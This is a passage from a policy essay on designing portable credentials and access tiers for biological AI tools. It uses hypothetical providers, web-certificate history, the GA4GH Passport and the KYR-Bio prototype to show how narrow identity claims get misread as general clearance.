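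*BioTIER* allows one exception, with extra vetting, for researchers who test whether developers have removed the dangerous knowledge from a model. *BioTIER* also tags prompts about select agents, so that a provider can keep refusing those even to verified scientists. The virologist might then have government approval to handle a pathogen but be unable to discuss some aspects of it with an AI model. The reason for this difference is that a written answer can be copied to anyone, whereas a laboratory can lock its freezer and count the vials.

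A limit also guards against the few malicious people who pass even a good screen. A tiny set of answers could contribute to a catastrophe, and few scientists ever need them, so the benefit of giving access to them probably does not outweigh that risk.

The strongest objection is that the few scientists who need this material may be doing the most important defensive work. But a provider can let people use dangerous material without letting them take it away. The epidemic-modelling group runs its model itself when a federal agency asks a question and briefs the agency on the results. The biodefence laboratory lets outsiders use its most sensitive systems, which combine AI with experiments, only on site and under supervision.

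*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for data used to train biological models. Approved scientists would send their code to a secure computing environment, and only results that passed a risk check could leave. Health researchers already use such environments for patient records, though not for training large AI models. Arrangements like these would keep defensive work possible, but a credential alone would not be enough to provide access, because someone must also run the facility and supervise the work.

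### Why approval for a tier travels badly

Suppose Anthropic admits the virologist to its life-sciences programme and records this in a signed credential that she shows to OpenAI. OpenAI would learn that Anthropic had made a decision about Anthropic's models. To use that decision, OpenAI would need to know which of its own functions the decision corresponds to, and the two companies have no common terms for that.

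Nor does anyone else. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lists the absence of standard capability thresholds among developers as a gap, along with the absence of any binding verification regime for access to models. The schemes that do exist sort different things:

| Scheme | What it sorts | Bands | Who can reach the most restricted band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and Butchello | Biological tools, by risk and kind of access | Four | Users with a reason (API) or a specific project (full model) |
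| *BioTIER* | Questions put to a model | Three | Nobody, except specially vetted testers |
| Bloomfield and colleagues | Data about pathogens | Five, numbered 0 to 4 | Qualified researchers, ideally in a secure computing environment |
| Anthropic | Requests, by area of biology | Public and verified | Members of its verification programme |
| OpenAI | Products | Separate programmes | Organisations and laboratories approved for GPT-Rosalind |

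The confusion is worse because different schemes use the same numbers. Carter and Butchello place the gene-therapy model at level 3. Bloomfield and colleagues would place the virus genomes used to train such a model at level 1 if nobody had added data on what the variants do. Laboratories also have biosafety levels from 1 to 4, which describe the precautions for physical work, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that their data levels do not correspond to these. A credential that said only "level 3" could therefore refer to a tool, a dataset or a laboratory.

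Some tiers serve purposes besides biosecurity. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is building an AI platform whose access tiers will also protect human genome data, clinical records, proprietary designs and licensed data, according to Carter and Olsen's *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*. A scientist might be denied access to one tier because of a contract, and another provider would be wrong to read that as doubt about her.

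CEPI wants clear, objective criteria set in advance. Participants at its workshops also wanted decisions about trusted users to depend on context, so that scientists anywhere in the world could qualify. Both aims are reasonable, but the more a decision depends on local context, the less a provider elsewhere can learn from it.

A label can also stay the same while the model it refers to changes. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more capable than Mythos 5 in its tests for chemical and biological risk, but released it with the same safeguards because it still fell short of the next risk tier. Capability can change a lot within a tier. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, the score of the model's public version rose from 24.7% to 52.6%. If the virologist's credential said "Mythos, life sciences", it would cover both models, though whoever approved her in June had only the weaker one to consider.

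A model's refusals can also change while its name stays the same. SecureBio retested four models on 2 July, weeks after the first test, with identical prompts and grading. The refusal rate on restricted prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for Grok 4.20. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95%. All four answered nearly the same share of harmless questions in both tests. The providers had apparently changed what the public could ask, so an authorization defined as "more than the public gets" would have changed too.

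A common vocabulary would help with some of this. SecureBio wants developers to agree on what counts as dangerous biological content and to treat that definition as a minimum standard, though it warns that uniform rules could give every model the same blind spots. A month after the framework appeared, Yassif wrote for NTI that the organization would next define clear risk tiers and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access. Even agreed tiers would go out of date unless someone kept rating new models against them.

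### Products, functions or projects

An authorization has to specify what it permits. Providers can specify a product, a function or a project, and the choice affects how portable the approval is and how much access it grants.

Products are the easiest to administer, because an account either has the product or does not. OpenAI specifies in *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that buying a subscription or joining a workspace does not give access to GPT-Rosalind, and that an organisation's approval determines which workspaces and products it can use. This is clear to everyone involved, but another provider learns almost nothing from a product's name. One name can also cover different permissions. Anyone can use a version of Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 online, but only people who show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download its weights.

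Functions fit scientists' work better. Anthropic treats virology, toxicology and molecular design as restricted areas, and every provider would recognise those terms. The virologist could tell any provider that she needs help with protein design. But the terms are broad. Protein design includes harmless enzymes, vaccines and toxins, and two providers could agree on the term while drawing the line between them in different places. A function claim needs a short definition, with examples of what it excludes.

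Approving a specific project is the narrowest form of authorization, and it lets a reviewer compare actual use with what was approved. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes agreements for access to sensitive data that would approve both the researcher and the institution and restrict use to projects in the public interest. OpenAI's biology terms likewise limit a customer to the activities in its approved application.

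The disadvantage is that research rarely stays within its original description. Suppose the virologist has approval to work on a vaccine against one virus, then starts on a related virus with the same methods. She needs a new approval, even if the second project is safer. If every approval covered a single project, she might apply several times a year, and she would have a strong incentive to describe each project as vaguely as the reviewer allowed.

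Project approval also exposes more of her work. A grant or project plan may reveal unpublished ideas to a company that does its own research. One person interviewed for Carter and Butchello's framework said some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. A portable credential that listed every project would give that information to every provider that read it.

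Providers should probably authorize researchers by function, and tie the approval to a specific project only where the function is dangerous enough to justify the paperwork. A general approval for designing viral carriers could cover API access to the gene-therapy model. Access to the level 4 weights should require a named project and an end date. The provider should record the product and version in its own files, where it can update them, and state in any credential that the decision was its own.

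When the virologist's project changes, the provider would need to review only the project, because the evidence of who she is and where she works would still be valid. When the provider releases a more capable model under the same label, it should review the tier. She should not have to apply again unless the provider decides that the function now needs stronger evidence.

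## How a narrow claim comes to be treated as general clearance

A credential that attests only a person's identity and employment does not authorise them to do anything. But if each organisation that handles it reads slightly more into it than the one before, it can end up giving the person access to a provider's most hazardous functions, even if no one lies or forges a document.

### One credential and three providers

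Suppose the virologist's university also employs a data analyst in its admissions office who has started taking evening classes in biology. The university gives him a credential with two true claims, that he is who he says he is and that he is on its staff. Over the next year he applies to three hypothetical AI providers, Alder, Birch and Cedar.

Alder hosts a tool that predicts whether two proteins will interact. The risk of misuse is so low that Alder only wants to keep out automated sign-ups, and the credential is more than enough for that. Alder's software labels the credential holder's account "verified researcher" because it has no other label for users whose identity it knows.

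Birch lets people use a model that designs variants of a gene-therapy virus. Before admitting an applicant, Birch should find out whether he works in science and what he wants the model for. One applicant mentions his Alder account on the form, and Birch's reviewer assumes Alder has already asked him those questions. She admits him and writes "approved for viral design" in his file.

Cedar's top tier covers dangerous pathogens, and Cedar normally asks for a named project and evidence of oversight. Its reviewer learns that two AI companies have already accepted this university employee, and that one of them trusts him with viral design. The reviewer decides that another review would only repeat theirs, and gives the employee access to the tier.

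| Organisation | What it looked at | What it recorded | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Passport and payroll | His identity; "staff" | Which job he does |
| Alder | The university's credential | "Verified researcher" | That he is not a researcher, and that Alder's tool needed almost no vetting |
| Birch | Alder's label | "Approved for viral design" | That nobody had asked about his training or purpose |
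| Cedar | Birch's and Alder's approvals | Access to the top tier | That both approvals rest on one payroll record |

Alder was right to open its tool, and its only mistake was the label. Birch then mistakenly treated a decision about a harmless tool as a finding about a person, and Cedar counted the same check several times.

That last mistake can look like extra care, because a file with several approvals seems safer than a file with one. Suppose a proper review misses one unsuitable applicant in ten. Three independent reviews would miss one in 1,000, but if Birch and Cedar copy Alder's result, all three still miss one in ten. The analyst's case is worse, since Alder never reviewed his suitability. Economists call this copying an information cascade, in which each newcomer has a sensible reason to follow the others but cannot see how little they knew.

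The chain is also hard to undo. If the analyst leaves the university, his employment claim lapses, but Cedar relied on Birch, which relied on Alder. The university does not know that Cedar exists, so it cannot tell Cedar that he has left.

### Why reviewers read in too much

Cedar wants to know whether the analyst would misuse a pathogen tool. It can't look that up, but it can check whether he has a job, and that check gradually replaces the original question. The shortcut seems to work because almost every applicant is harmless. A reviewer who admits everyone with a university post will be right nearly every time, whether or not having a post makes misuse less likely. Anthropic avoided this mistake in its subscription plan for scientists, where a verified post earns a discount but doesn't unlock any restricted function.

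Summary labels make it easier to mistake a narrow claim for general clearance. Suppose an issuer checked one researcher's passport in person, but she has no biosafety training. Another researcher has excellent training but proved her identity with only an emailed code. A scheme that grades people from one to three might put both at level two. A provider worried about impostors should prefer the first researcher, and a provider worried about accidents should prefer the second, but neither provider could tell them apart from the level alone. NIST had a milder version of this problem until 2017, because it graded identity proofing and login strength together on a single four-level scale. It then split them so that an agency could require a strong login without also requiring a thorough identity check.

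A credential can also be misread because of what it leaves out. The analyst's credential lists no functions, so Birch's reviewer could take it to cover none of them or to exclude none of them. Driving licences avoid this ambiguity because they list classes of vehicle, and everyone knows that a class missing from the list is forbidden. Researcher credentials have no such convention yet. A program that searches a credential for restrictions and admits the user when it finds none is treating an omission as permission, and it can repeat that mistake very quickly.

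Cedar also has a financial reason to accept Birch's approval. Suppose Cedar receives 2,000 applications a year and a careful review takes a scientist three hours. Reviewing them all would take 6,000 hours, the full-time work of three or four people, whereas accepting Birch's approval takes seconds. If one applicant in 10,000 is malicious, Cedar would see one about every five years, so it could pay reviewers for years before they caught anyone. A laboratory that waits six weeks for Cedar may also go to a competitor that approves it the same day.

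Cedar would pay for the reviews, but if it admitted the wrong person, most of the harm would fall on other people, which is a standard reason to expect too little care. Still, a company whose model helped someone cause an outbreak could lose its business, so it has a strong motive to review the top tier closely. The incentive to take too little care is probably strongest in the middle tiers, where a disaster seems remote. There is no public evidence that an AI provider has loosened its vetting to win biology customers, so this cause is only inferred from the incentives.

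Approval can also spread within an organisation beyond the people it was meant for. Suppose a university joins OpenAI's biology programme for a diagnostics group of eight, and its IT department then manages access through the medical faculty's mailing list of 900. All 900 people would have the tools, though nobody decided that they should. An outsider who hears that "the university is approved" may even assume that any employee, including an admissions analyst, is an approved user. OpenAI's requirements to name a responsible lead and review access periodically should catch the mailing list error, if someone carries them out.

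The last cause is that a provider can improve a model under the same name, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so an approval that was sound in January may give access to a much stronger model by June. Unlike the other causes, this one doesn't require anyone to misread a claim.

### What happened with website certificates

The web has used portable credentials for decades. A website certificate is a signed file in which a company called a certificate authority states that whoever holds a particular key controls a particular web address. Browsers use the certificate to encrypt the connection, and for many years they marked encrypted connections with a padlock. The authority is the issuer, the website is the holder, and the visitor relies on the result when deciding whether to type in a password.

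A domain-validated certificate, the basic type, attests that the owner controls the address, not that the owner is honest. Phishing sites, which imitate real companies to collect passwords and card numbers, can therefore hold accurate certificates. The industry group APWG regularly counts these sites. In its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2017*, almost a quarter of 54,631 phishing sites used encryption, up from less than 3% a year earlier. The share rose to almost three-quarters in its report for the fourth quarter of 2019 and to 83% in its report for the first quarter of 2021, when 94.5% of the certificates on phishing sites were domain-validated.

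Part of the rise followed the spread of encryption across the web. By 2023, more than 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows were encrypted, according to 9to5Google's *Chrome replacing HTTPS lock icon as part of Material You redesign* (2023). If about 95% of legitimate pages and 83% of phishing pages show a padlock, seeing one improves the odds that a page is legitimate by only about a seventh. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different years and count different things, but better figures would probably still show that the padlock is weak evidence. The same icon was stronger evidence when certificates were rare and cost money.

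Many people kept reading the padlock as a sign of a safe site. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 people for *It builds trust with the customers* (2022) and found that 89% had misconceptions about what the padlock meant. Institutions had helped create these misconceptions through security training that focused on looking for the lock, according to the FBI's *Cyber Actors Exploit 'Secure' Websites In Phishing Campaigns*, and the bureau now had to tell people not to trust a site because of it. The problem was limited, though, as only 23 to 44% of the survey's respondents mentioned the padlock when judging whether a site was trustworthy. In 2023, Google replaced the icon with a neutral one that looks like a settings control.

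### Extended validation and "Stripe, Inc"

Certificate authorities also sold a stronger product, the extended-validation (EV) certificate. For this, the authority checks that a registered company is behind the website, and browsers used to display the company's name beside the address. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) points out that even EV certificates were never meant to verify that the company was law-abiding, trustworthy or safe.

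In December 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll showed that an accurate company name may not identify the company users expect. Stripe, the payments company, is incorporated in Delaware. Carroll registered another "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained an Extended Validation (EV) certificate for it. By his account, quoted in *Extended Validation Is Broken* (Bramus, 2018), this took less than an hour of work and about $177. The certificate arrived about 48 hours after the company was incorporated. Safari then showed only "Stripe, Inc" in place of the site's address (Willison, 2017, *12th December 2017*).

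Nobody had made a false statement. Comodo, the issuing authority, revoked the certificate in March 2018, but another authority soon certified the same Kentucky company. Hardeman (2018), who followed certificate policy as an outsider, wrote to a Mozilla mailing list that he was aghast. Ryan Sleevi replied that the new certificate fully complied with the industry's rules for extended validation. The rules required a check that the company existed, which it did, but visitors wanted to know whether it was the company they had in mind.

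Thompson and colleagues at Google then tested whether the company name affected what people did. From 15 to 28 January 2019, they hid the EV indicator from a random 1% of users of Chrome's standard release and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of browsers. The sites were genuine, but a real site without its indicator looks just like a perfect copy without a certificate for the right company. If people relied on the indicator, some of those who couldn't see it should have hesitated.

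| Behaviour on sites with EV certificates | Indicator shown | Indicator hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Page visits that included submitting a form | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Offers to fill in a saved payment card that users accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Page visits that included starting a download | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Page visits that ended with the user closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Page visits in which the user opened the site-information panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

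Only the difference in the bottom row was statistically significant. Users who saw the indicator clicked on it more, but they may have been curious or clicked by accident, and they hardly ever used the panel it opened. The experiment was large enough to make the other results informative. For instance, the difference in form submissions was probably no bigger than 0.4 percentage points in either direction. Among the 20 most visited EV sites, one got noticeably fewer visits when the indicator was missing, though the researchers could not adjust that count for how much each group browsed overall.

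In a separate survey, Thompson and colleagues showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or HSBC. The indicator showed the correct country code, no code, or the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. The wrong codes resembled Carroll's trick of using the right name in the wrong jurisdiction. People felt equally comfortable logging in regardless of the code, and at most 8% of any group mentioned that it looked odd. One participant noticed "MX" on the PayPal page but still thought it seemed legitimate.

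Google announced in August 2019 that Chrome 77 would move the company name out of the address bar and into the panel behind the padlock. In an explanation published by Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser, the Chrome security team cited this research and older laboratory studies, and complained that the names could be confusing. The team conceded that no single study proved the indicator useless. The researchers worked for Google, which is a reason for some caution, but the small independent studies of the 2000s had pointed the same way. Mozilla planned a similar change to Firefox, and one reason it gave in *Intent to Ship* was that different companies can have the same name.

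These results show that people mostly ignored the EV indicator, not that they trusted it too much. People read too much into the padlock, which attested less and which many more of them used, and anyone who fully trusted the padlock had no use for the EV indicator. In the country-code survey, 16 to 35% of those who gave a reason, depending on the group, said they felt comfortable because of the padlock or another sign of encryption, while about 1% mentioned the EV certificate.

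APWG found only 11 phishing sites with EV certificates in early 2021, and all 11 were legitimate sites that criminals had hacked. Criminals may not have sought EV certificates of their own because the weakest certificate served their purpose. On the hacked sites, the certificate still correctly named the company, but someone else controlled the page. Similarly, approval of a university can cover people whom nobody there has supervised.

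### Where the comparison fails

An AI provider is in a much better position than an online shopper to check what a credential attests. The shopper sees dozens of sites a day, has a few seconds for each, and cannot ask a certificate authority what it checked. Cedar has staff, lawyers and time, so it can read the university's policy, telephone the issuer, and wait for an answer before deciding. It also deals with thousands of applicants rather than billions of page views, and expects to answer for its decisions. A finding that ordinary users misread a padlock is therefore weak evidence of how carefully a trained reviewer would read a credential.

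However, expertise in running a system evidently does not guarantee a good understanding of what its credentials prove. Apple's engineers replaced the address in Safari with a company name, which gave a legal fact too much weight for every user. Thompson and colleagues report that *If HTTPS Were Secure, I Wouldn't Need 2FA*, by Krombholz, Busse and colleagues, found many misconceptions about the benefits of web encryption among both system administrators and ordinary users.

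Much of a provider's vetting will also run as software. A careful person may write the rule, but the software will apply it to thousands of applications without that person's judgment. If the rule treats "verified researcher" as sufficient for a tier, the admissions analyst will qualify too.

Browser makers took years to retire the padlock, even though they had plenty of evidence that it misled people. Phishing victims complain to their banks, and APWG counted 245,771 phishing sites in January 2021 alone. A provider that reads too much into credentials would have less evidence. Malicious researchers are so rare that it may see no consequence for a decade, and the first warning from its own experience would be the case it most needed to prevent.

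### Social Security numbers

Large institutions have made the same mistake with Social Security numbers. The US government began issuing the numbers in 1936 to track workers' earnings. Because a number works well for distinguishing one John Smith from another, employers, banks, tax officials and clinics all began using it in their records. Over time, many also began to treat knowing the number as proof that a caller was the person it belonged to.

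Using a Social Security number both to sort records and to prove identity creates a conflict, because thousands of organisations must know the number to sort records by it, but proof of identity requires something other people do not know. Many professionals at banks surely understood this, yet banks kept asking for the number because nearly every adult had one and asking cost nothing, while setting up a separate secret for each customer cost money. In 2017, thieves took the numbers of more than 140 million Americans from the credit-reporting company Equifax, and those people could not easily get new ones.

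From 1946 to 1972, the government printed a notice on the cards saying they were not for identification. But a clerk who asked for the number over the telephone never saw the notice. Similarly, Birch's reviewer saw Alder's label but not the university's credential.

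## Writing limits into the credential and into the provider's check

A clerk could easily miss the notice on a Social Security card, but the GA4GH Passport, a credential for genomics researchers, puts its limits inside each permission, where the software that opens the data has to read them. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international coalition for sharing genetic and health data, approved the Passport as a technical standard in 2019.

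### Registered and controlled access

People who give their DNA to research agree to some uses of it and not to others, so whoever holds the data has to control who sees it. *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions* (Voisin, Linden and colleagues, 2021) describes three tiers of access: anyone can use open data, recognised researchers can use registered data, and a data access committee reviews each project that proposes to use controlled data.

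*Registered access* (Dyke, Linden and colleagues, 2018) describes how the registered tier should work. A researcher proves her identity, gives details of her job, and accepts standard terms, which include keeping the data secure and not trying to identify the people it came from. She can then use the data in the tier without a review of her project. She counts as a researcher if her institution confirms that she is one, or if a colleague whose own institution has confirmed them vouches for her. Someone who got access through a colleague cannot vouch for anyone else.

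Registered access is deliberately a general clearance, and Dyke and colleagues acknowledge that it in effect leaves the decision to the researcher's employer or profession. That is reasonable for modest-risk data, and AI providers could do the same for their most harmless tools, but it would be a poor way to grant access to a tool that works with dangerous pathogens. Even for modest risks, Dyke and colleagues often found it harder to settle which institutions to trust than to verify a person's identity and role.

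### What a visa records

A Passport is a bundle of signed statements called visas, which may come from several organisations. GA4GH defines five standard types.

| Visa type | What it states | Nearest kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation and role | The person's role at a named institution, such as faculty at Cambridge | Affiliation |
| Researcher status | The person meets a named standard for being a researcher | Affiliation, or vouching |
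| Accepted terms and policies | The person, or their organisation, has acknowledged particular terms | None: it is a promise |
| Controlled access grant | The person may use a named dataset | Authorization |
| Linked identities | Accounts at different organisations belong to the same person | Identity |

A researcher credential should also record promises, because an AI provider may care whether a virologist has agreed not to share a model's output. GA4GH has no standard visa for training, though organisations can add their own types in coordination with it. A service that offers registered access must check for two visas, one for researcher status and one for accepted terms, and both must cite the same version of the rules, so a university job alone is not enough to get access.

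Each visa names the organisation that made the statement. An optional second field shows the authority behind it, which can be the researcher, a peer, the organisation's computer system, an official who can bind the organisation, or a committee that decides on access. "Faculty at Stanford" is much weaker evidence when it comes from the researcher than from a signing official, and the field lets software tell the two apart. If the field is blank, the software must treat the authority as unknown, and refuse wherever its policy requires a particular one.

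A visa also records the date a fact was confirmed separately from the date the visa was signed. In GA4GH's own example, a Stanford official confirmed a researcher's position almost a year before the issuer signed the visa. A service that checked only the signature date would mistake an old fact for a recent one. With both dates, a service can set its own limit on how old a fact may be.

GA4GH calls the service that checks a Passport a clearinghouse. The clearinghouse must ignore every visa that it does not need for the current request. It must also ignore any visa unless it can trust the organisation that made the statement, the one that signed it and the one that assembled the Passport. According to Voisin and colleagues, it denies access by default if any requirement fails. Software that followed these rules at Birch, the hypothetical provider that admitted the admissions analyst, would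 have discarded Alder's label before a reviewer could give it any weight.

### Why a grant names one dataset

A data access committee checks who the applicant is and whether the proposed research fits the uses that the dataset's participants allowed. Participants in another study may have allowed different uses, so the committee's decision does not apply to their data. A grant therefore names one dataset and the committee responsible for it. The European Genome-phenome Archive, a large store of human genetic data, requires a specific visa from a specific committee for each controlled dataset. In 2021 it handled the decisions of 1,349 committees.

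Grants can also depend on other visas. GA4GH gives the example of a Stanford researcher with access to two datasets. For one, the committee's own system keeps checking that she still holds her post and withdraws the grant if she leaves. For the other, the grant includes a condition that it works only alongside a current visa, from a Stanford official or Stanford's own system, stating that she is on the medical faculty. If she moves, that visa lapses and the grant stops working, even if nobody tells the committee. A condition like this could have ended the analyst's access at Cedar once he left the university.

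The condition takes effect only as quickly as the affiliation visa is updated. CINECA's *Passport is the glue between the researcher, data and computing* recommends checking the researcher's position each time she logs in. When a decision depends on several visas, GA4GH applies the earliest expiry date to all of them.

Three groups had adopted the standard by 2021. ELIXIR, Europe's infrastructure for life-science data, had 32 services in production or testing that read Passports. The US National Institutes of Health was connecting its main genetic database, and the charity Autism Speaks had used Passports since 2019 to control access to a collection of several thousand genomes. The NIH also has its own type of visa. According to GA4GH's registry, each visa holds several authorizations, with a detailed list of attributes for each, so it needs fewer signatures but keeps the permissions separate.

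This is good evidence that separate, narrow permissions can work at scale. Voisin and colleagues report no figures for wrongful access, however, so their paper doesn't show whether these permissions prevent misuse. They also report no figures for time saved, and several of them work for organisations that built or adopted the system.

The comparison with AI also fails for grants. A genomic grant can apply at several computing centres because each may hold an identical copy of the dataset, and the committee's decision covers every copy. Different AI providers' tools are not copies of each other, so for AI the portable part of a Passport would be the visas about the person.

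### KYR-Bio

*Know Your Researcher Bio* (Chew, 2026) describes a prototype credential for biological AI tools, DNA orders and benchtop machines that make DNA. Chew, at Cornell University, built it during an Apart Research hackathon in April 2026. A researcher applies once to an issuer, with evidence of identity, organisation and intended use, and requests particular scopes. A human reviewer approves some or all of those scopes. The researcher keeps the signed credential in a browser extension and can present it to any participating service.

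The credential records whether the holder is an individual or an organisation's delegate, along with their organisation and role. It includes how strongly the issuer checked their identity, which body reviewed them, and the level of monitoring they need. It also carries a fingerprint of the evidence summary, which can show later whether anyone altered the summary but does not reveal what is in it. The two fields that matter most for access are a trust tier from T1 to T3, which the reviewer assigns, and a list of approved scopes. Chew defines four scopes:

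- managed access to AI tools with biological capabilities;
- checkout for low-risk DNA orders that have passed sequence screening;
- use of sensitive functions on a benchtop DNA synthesizer;
- a request for an exemption to order a sequence of concern, which always goes to a reviewer.

When a researcher presents the credential, the service's software runs eight checks in order:

1. The request is complete and in the right format.
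2. The issuer's signature is valid.
3. The issuer is on the list of trusted issuers.
4. The issuer has a record of this credential.
5. A status list no more than five minutes old shows that nobody has revoked or suspended it. If the software cannot get a fresh list, it refuses.
6. Today's date falls within the credential's dates.
7. The holder has proved possession of the right key, in answer to a challenge made for this service, scope and request.
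8. The requested scope is among those the reviewer approved.

The service applies its own policy only after these checks, and can allow the request, deny it or send it to a person. Checking scope separately is the most useful feature, because a genuine credential presented by its rightful holder can pass seven checks and still fail on scope. A program that stopped after verifying the signature would accept that credential, repeating the mistake people made with the padlock.

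Chew tested the software on 22 invented cases, and it gave the expected result in all of them.

| What the test presented | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A valid credential with the right scope | 2 | Allowed |
| A valid credential with the wrong scope: a DNA-order scope at the AI portal, or a scope the reviewer had not approved | 2 | Denied |
| A revoked, suspended or expired credential, or one not yet in force | 4 | Denied |
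| An invalid signature or an untrusted issuer | 2 | Denied |
| The wrong holder, or no proof from the holder | 2 | Denied |
| A proof made for another service, scope, credential or request, or one already used | 5 | Denied |
| A service that the system does not know | 1 | Denied |
| A DNA order without screening results, a flagged sequence, or signs that the user is trying to widen their access | 3 | Sent to a person |
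| The same signs in a request for an unapproved scope | 1 | Denied, with an alert to reviewers |

In the AI portal case, there was no problem with the person or the credential, but the software refused because permission to order DNA does not include permission to use an AI tool.

These results show that the software follows its own rules, but Chew says they are not real-world validation. Chew notes that the tests included no real applicants, so nobody knows whether reviewers would judge real applicants correctly. The tests also simulated the holder's proof of possession. The prototype assumes a single trusted issuer and leaves open who should be allowed to issue credentials, how appeals would work, and what happens when countries disagree. Chew describes these open questions as governance problems that cryptography cannot solve.

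A weakness of this design is that one scope covers all biological AI tools. The harmless tool that predicts whether proteins interact and the tool for dangerous pathogens would both require "managed access", so the same credential would work for both. A provider could use its own policy to tell them apart, but that policy would most easily test the trust tier. Chew's software already has a refusal code for a tier that is too low, although none of the 22 cases lists it as the reason for a refusal. A provider could easily end up admitting everyone at T3 to every tool, and a validly signed credential would again serve as general clearance.

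The provider also can't see the intended use when it needs to. Chew keeps the applicant's description of their work with the issuer, and shows the service little more than a pseudonym, the scopes, the tier and the credential's status. This protects unpublished ideas, but a provider's reviewer would have no declared purpose to compare with a suspicious series of requests, and no name to check against a sanctions list. Chew could fix the scope problem by splitting the AI scope into functions and dropping the tier. The privacy problem is harder, and the right solution probably depends on how hazardous the tool is.

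### Six rules and the mistakes they prevent

The Passport and KYR-Bio suggest most of the following rules. Each rule addresses a way that a credential like the analyst's could take on extra meaning as it passes from one organisation to the next.

| Rule | Mistake it prevents | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep claims separate and give no overall score | A summary level hides which checks a person passed | Issuer |
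| Refuse whatever no claim states | Software treats an omission as permission | Provider |
| Trust an issuer only for claims it is competent to make | An easy fact, such as a job, stands in for a harder question | Provider |
| Name the function, purpose, provider and end date | An approval spreads to other people and tools, or outlasts the model it was meant for | Provider, when it writes an authorization |
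| State what nobody checked | A reviewer assumes that an earlier organisation asked | Issuer |
| Never count another provider's approval as evidence | Several approvals rest on a single check | Provider |

*xChk* (MacGuire, 2026) describes an identity service that passes on each proof a user has supplied as a separate claim and lets each website decide which claims are sufficient. With this design, every provider has to write a policy, which a two-person team with a protein model may not have time to do. Such a team could copy a published policy for low-risk tools. A large provider may also want to combine claims into a score for its own use, which does little harm as long as the score never leaves the company.

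Refusing any request that the credential's claims don't cover will turn away honest researchers whose issuers forgot to include a claim. A refusal should therefore name the missing claim so that the researcher can get it. KYR-Bio's software already returns a reason with each decision.

**Competent issuers.** KYR-Bio's list shows only whether an issuer is trusted, not which claims it is trusted to make. When there are several issuers, a provider needs a list of the claims each one may make. The university can state that the virologist works there, and a training body can state that she passed its course. Anthropic decides who may use Mythos, so if the university also signed a claim that she may use it, the software should discard that claim but still accept the one about her job.

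The claim should state the function, purpose, provider, end date and holder. Without a named holder, an approval for "the university" could let in everyone on a 900-person mailing list. An end date limits the damage when a provider improves a model without changing its name. Naming the provider also helps protect privacy. If the virologist's authorization works only at Birch, she need not show Cedar her project.

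**Unchecked topics.** An issuer could not list everything it did not check. It could instead use a fixed list of topics (identity, post, field of work, training, purpose, official records and supervision) and mark each one "checked" or "not checked." Some providers might count "not checked" against a researcher, but they would see it on nearly every credential and should soon get used to it.

**Other providers' approvals.** Genomics, by contrast, may be moving toward accepting approvals from other committees. Members of the Autism Sharing Initiative, a research network, can agree to admit researchers whom another member's committee has approved. GA4GH also planned to look into letting a committee do a lighter review when another committee has already approved a project for data with similar conditions of use. This saves time, and the risk is modest when both committees ask the same question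 about similar data. AI providers have no shared conditions of use, so one provider cannot tell what question another's approval answered. The rule covers only approvals. If Alder has banned someone for confirmed misuse, the ban gives Birch information that no university would have provided.

### A sample credential and three requests

If the virologist is working on a vaccine that uses a harmless virus as a carrier, her credential might contain the following claims on 10 March. Each row is signed separately, and a key that only she controls ties them all to her.

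| Claim | What it states | Who states it | Last checked | Ends | Not checked or not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name and date of birth; passport and face checked in person | An identity service | 12 January | 12 January next year | Her work, her record, her intentions |
| Affiliation | Research staff, virology department | University personnel office | 1 March | 31 March | What she uses AI tools for |
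| Training | Passed a course on dual-use research, with her score | University biosafety office | 20 October | None; each provider decides how recent it must be | Skill at the bench, conduct |
| Authorization | May design carrier viruses with Birch's hosted tool, for the vaccine project, while her affiliation claim is current | Birch | 1 February | 30 June | Other functions, other projects, the downloadable model, other providers |

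The virologist asks Birch's hosted tool for carrier designs for her vaccine. Birch's software checks the signatures, the status of each claim and her proof that she holds the key. It accepts the university as a source on employment and Birch as the source on access to Birch's tool. The function, purpose, provider and date all match, and her affiliation is current, so the request goes through. Her access runs to 31 March, the earliest end date among the claims it depends on. If the university renews the affiliation claim each month, she keeps access until 30 June without doing anything.

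She then asks to download the model so that she can run it in her laboratory. The software denies the request because the authorization covers only the hosted tool, even though all the signatures are still valid and Birch has no reason to trust her less than it did an hour ago. It displays a message that she needs a new authorization, with a list of the documents to send.

She applies to use Cedar's own carrier-design tool. She sends the identity, affiliation and training claims but leaves out Birch's authorization, which Cedar's software would have ignored. The software accepts the three claims, so nobody at Cedar asks for her passport or certificate again. It flags that she has no authorization from Cedar and has sent no evidence about the project, then passes the application to a reviewer, who can focus on what she plans to do. If the reviewer is satisfied, they write an authorization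 in Cedar's name with its own end date.

Birch's software would have rejected the admissions analyst, because it would have checked for a research post and his affiliation claim would have read "administrative staff, admissions office".

### What code cannot enforce

Software can compare a request with a claim, but it cannot determine whether the claim was true when the issuer signed it, whether the virologist typed her real purpose, or what she does with a design after saving it. According to Chew, a signed credential also does not eliminate insider threats, coercion or changes in behaviour after the review.

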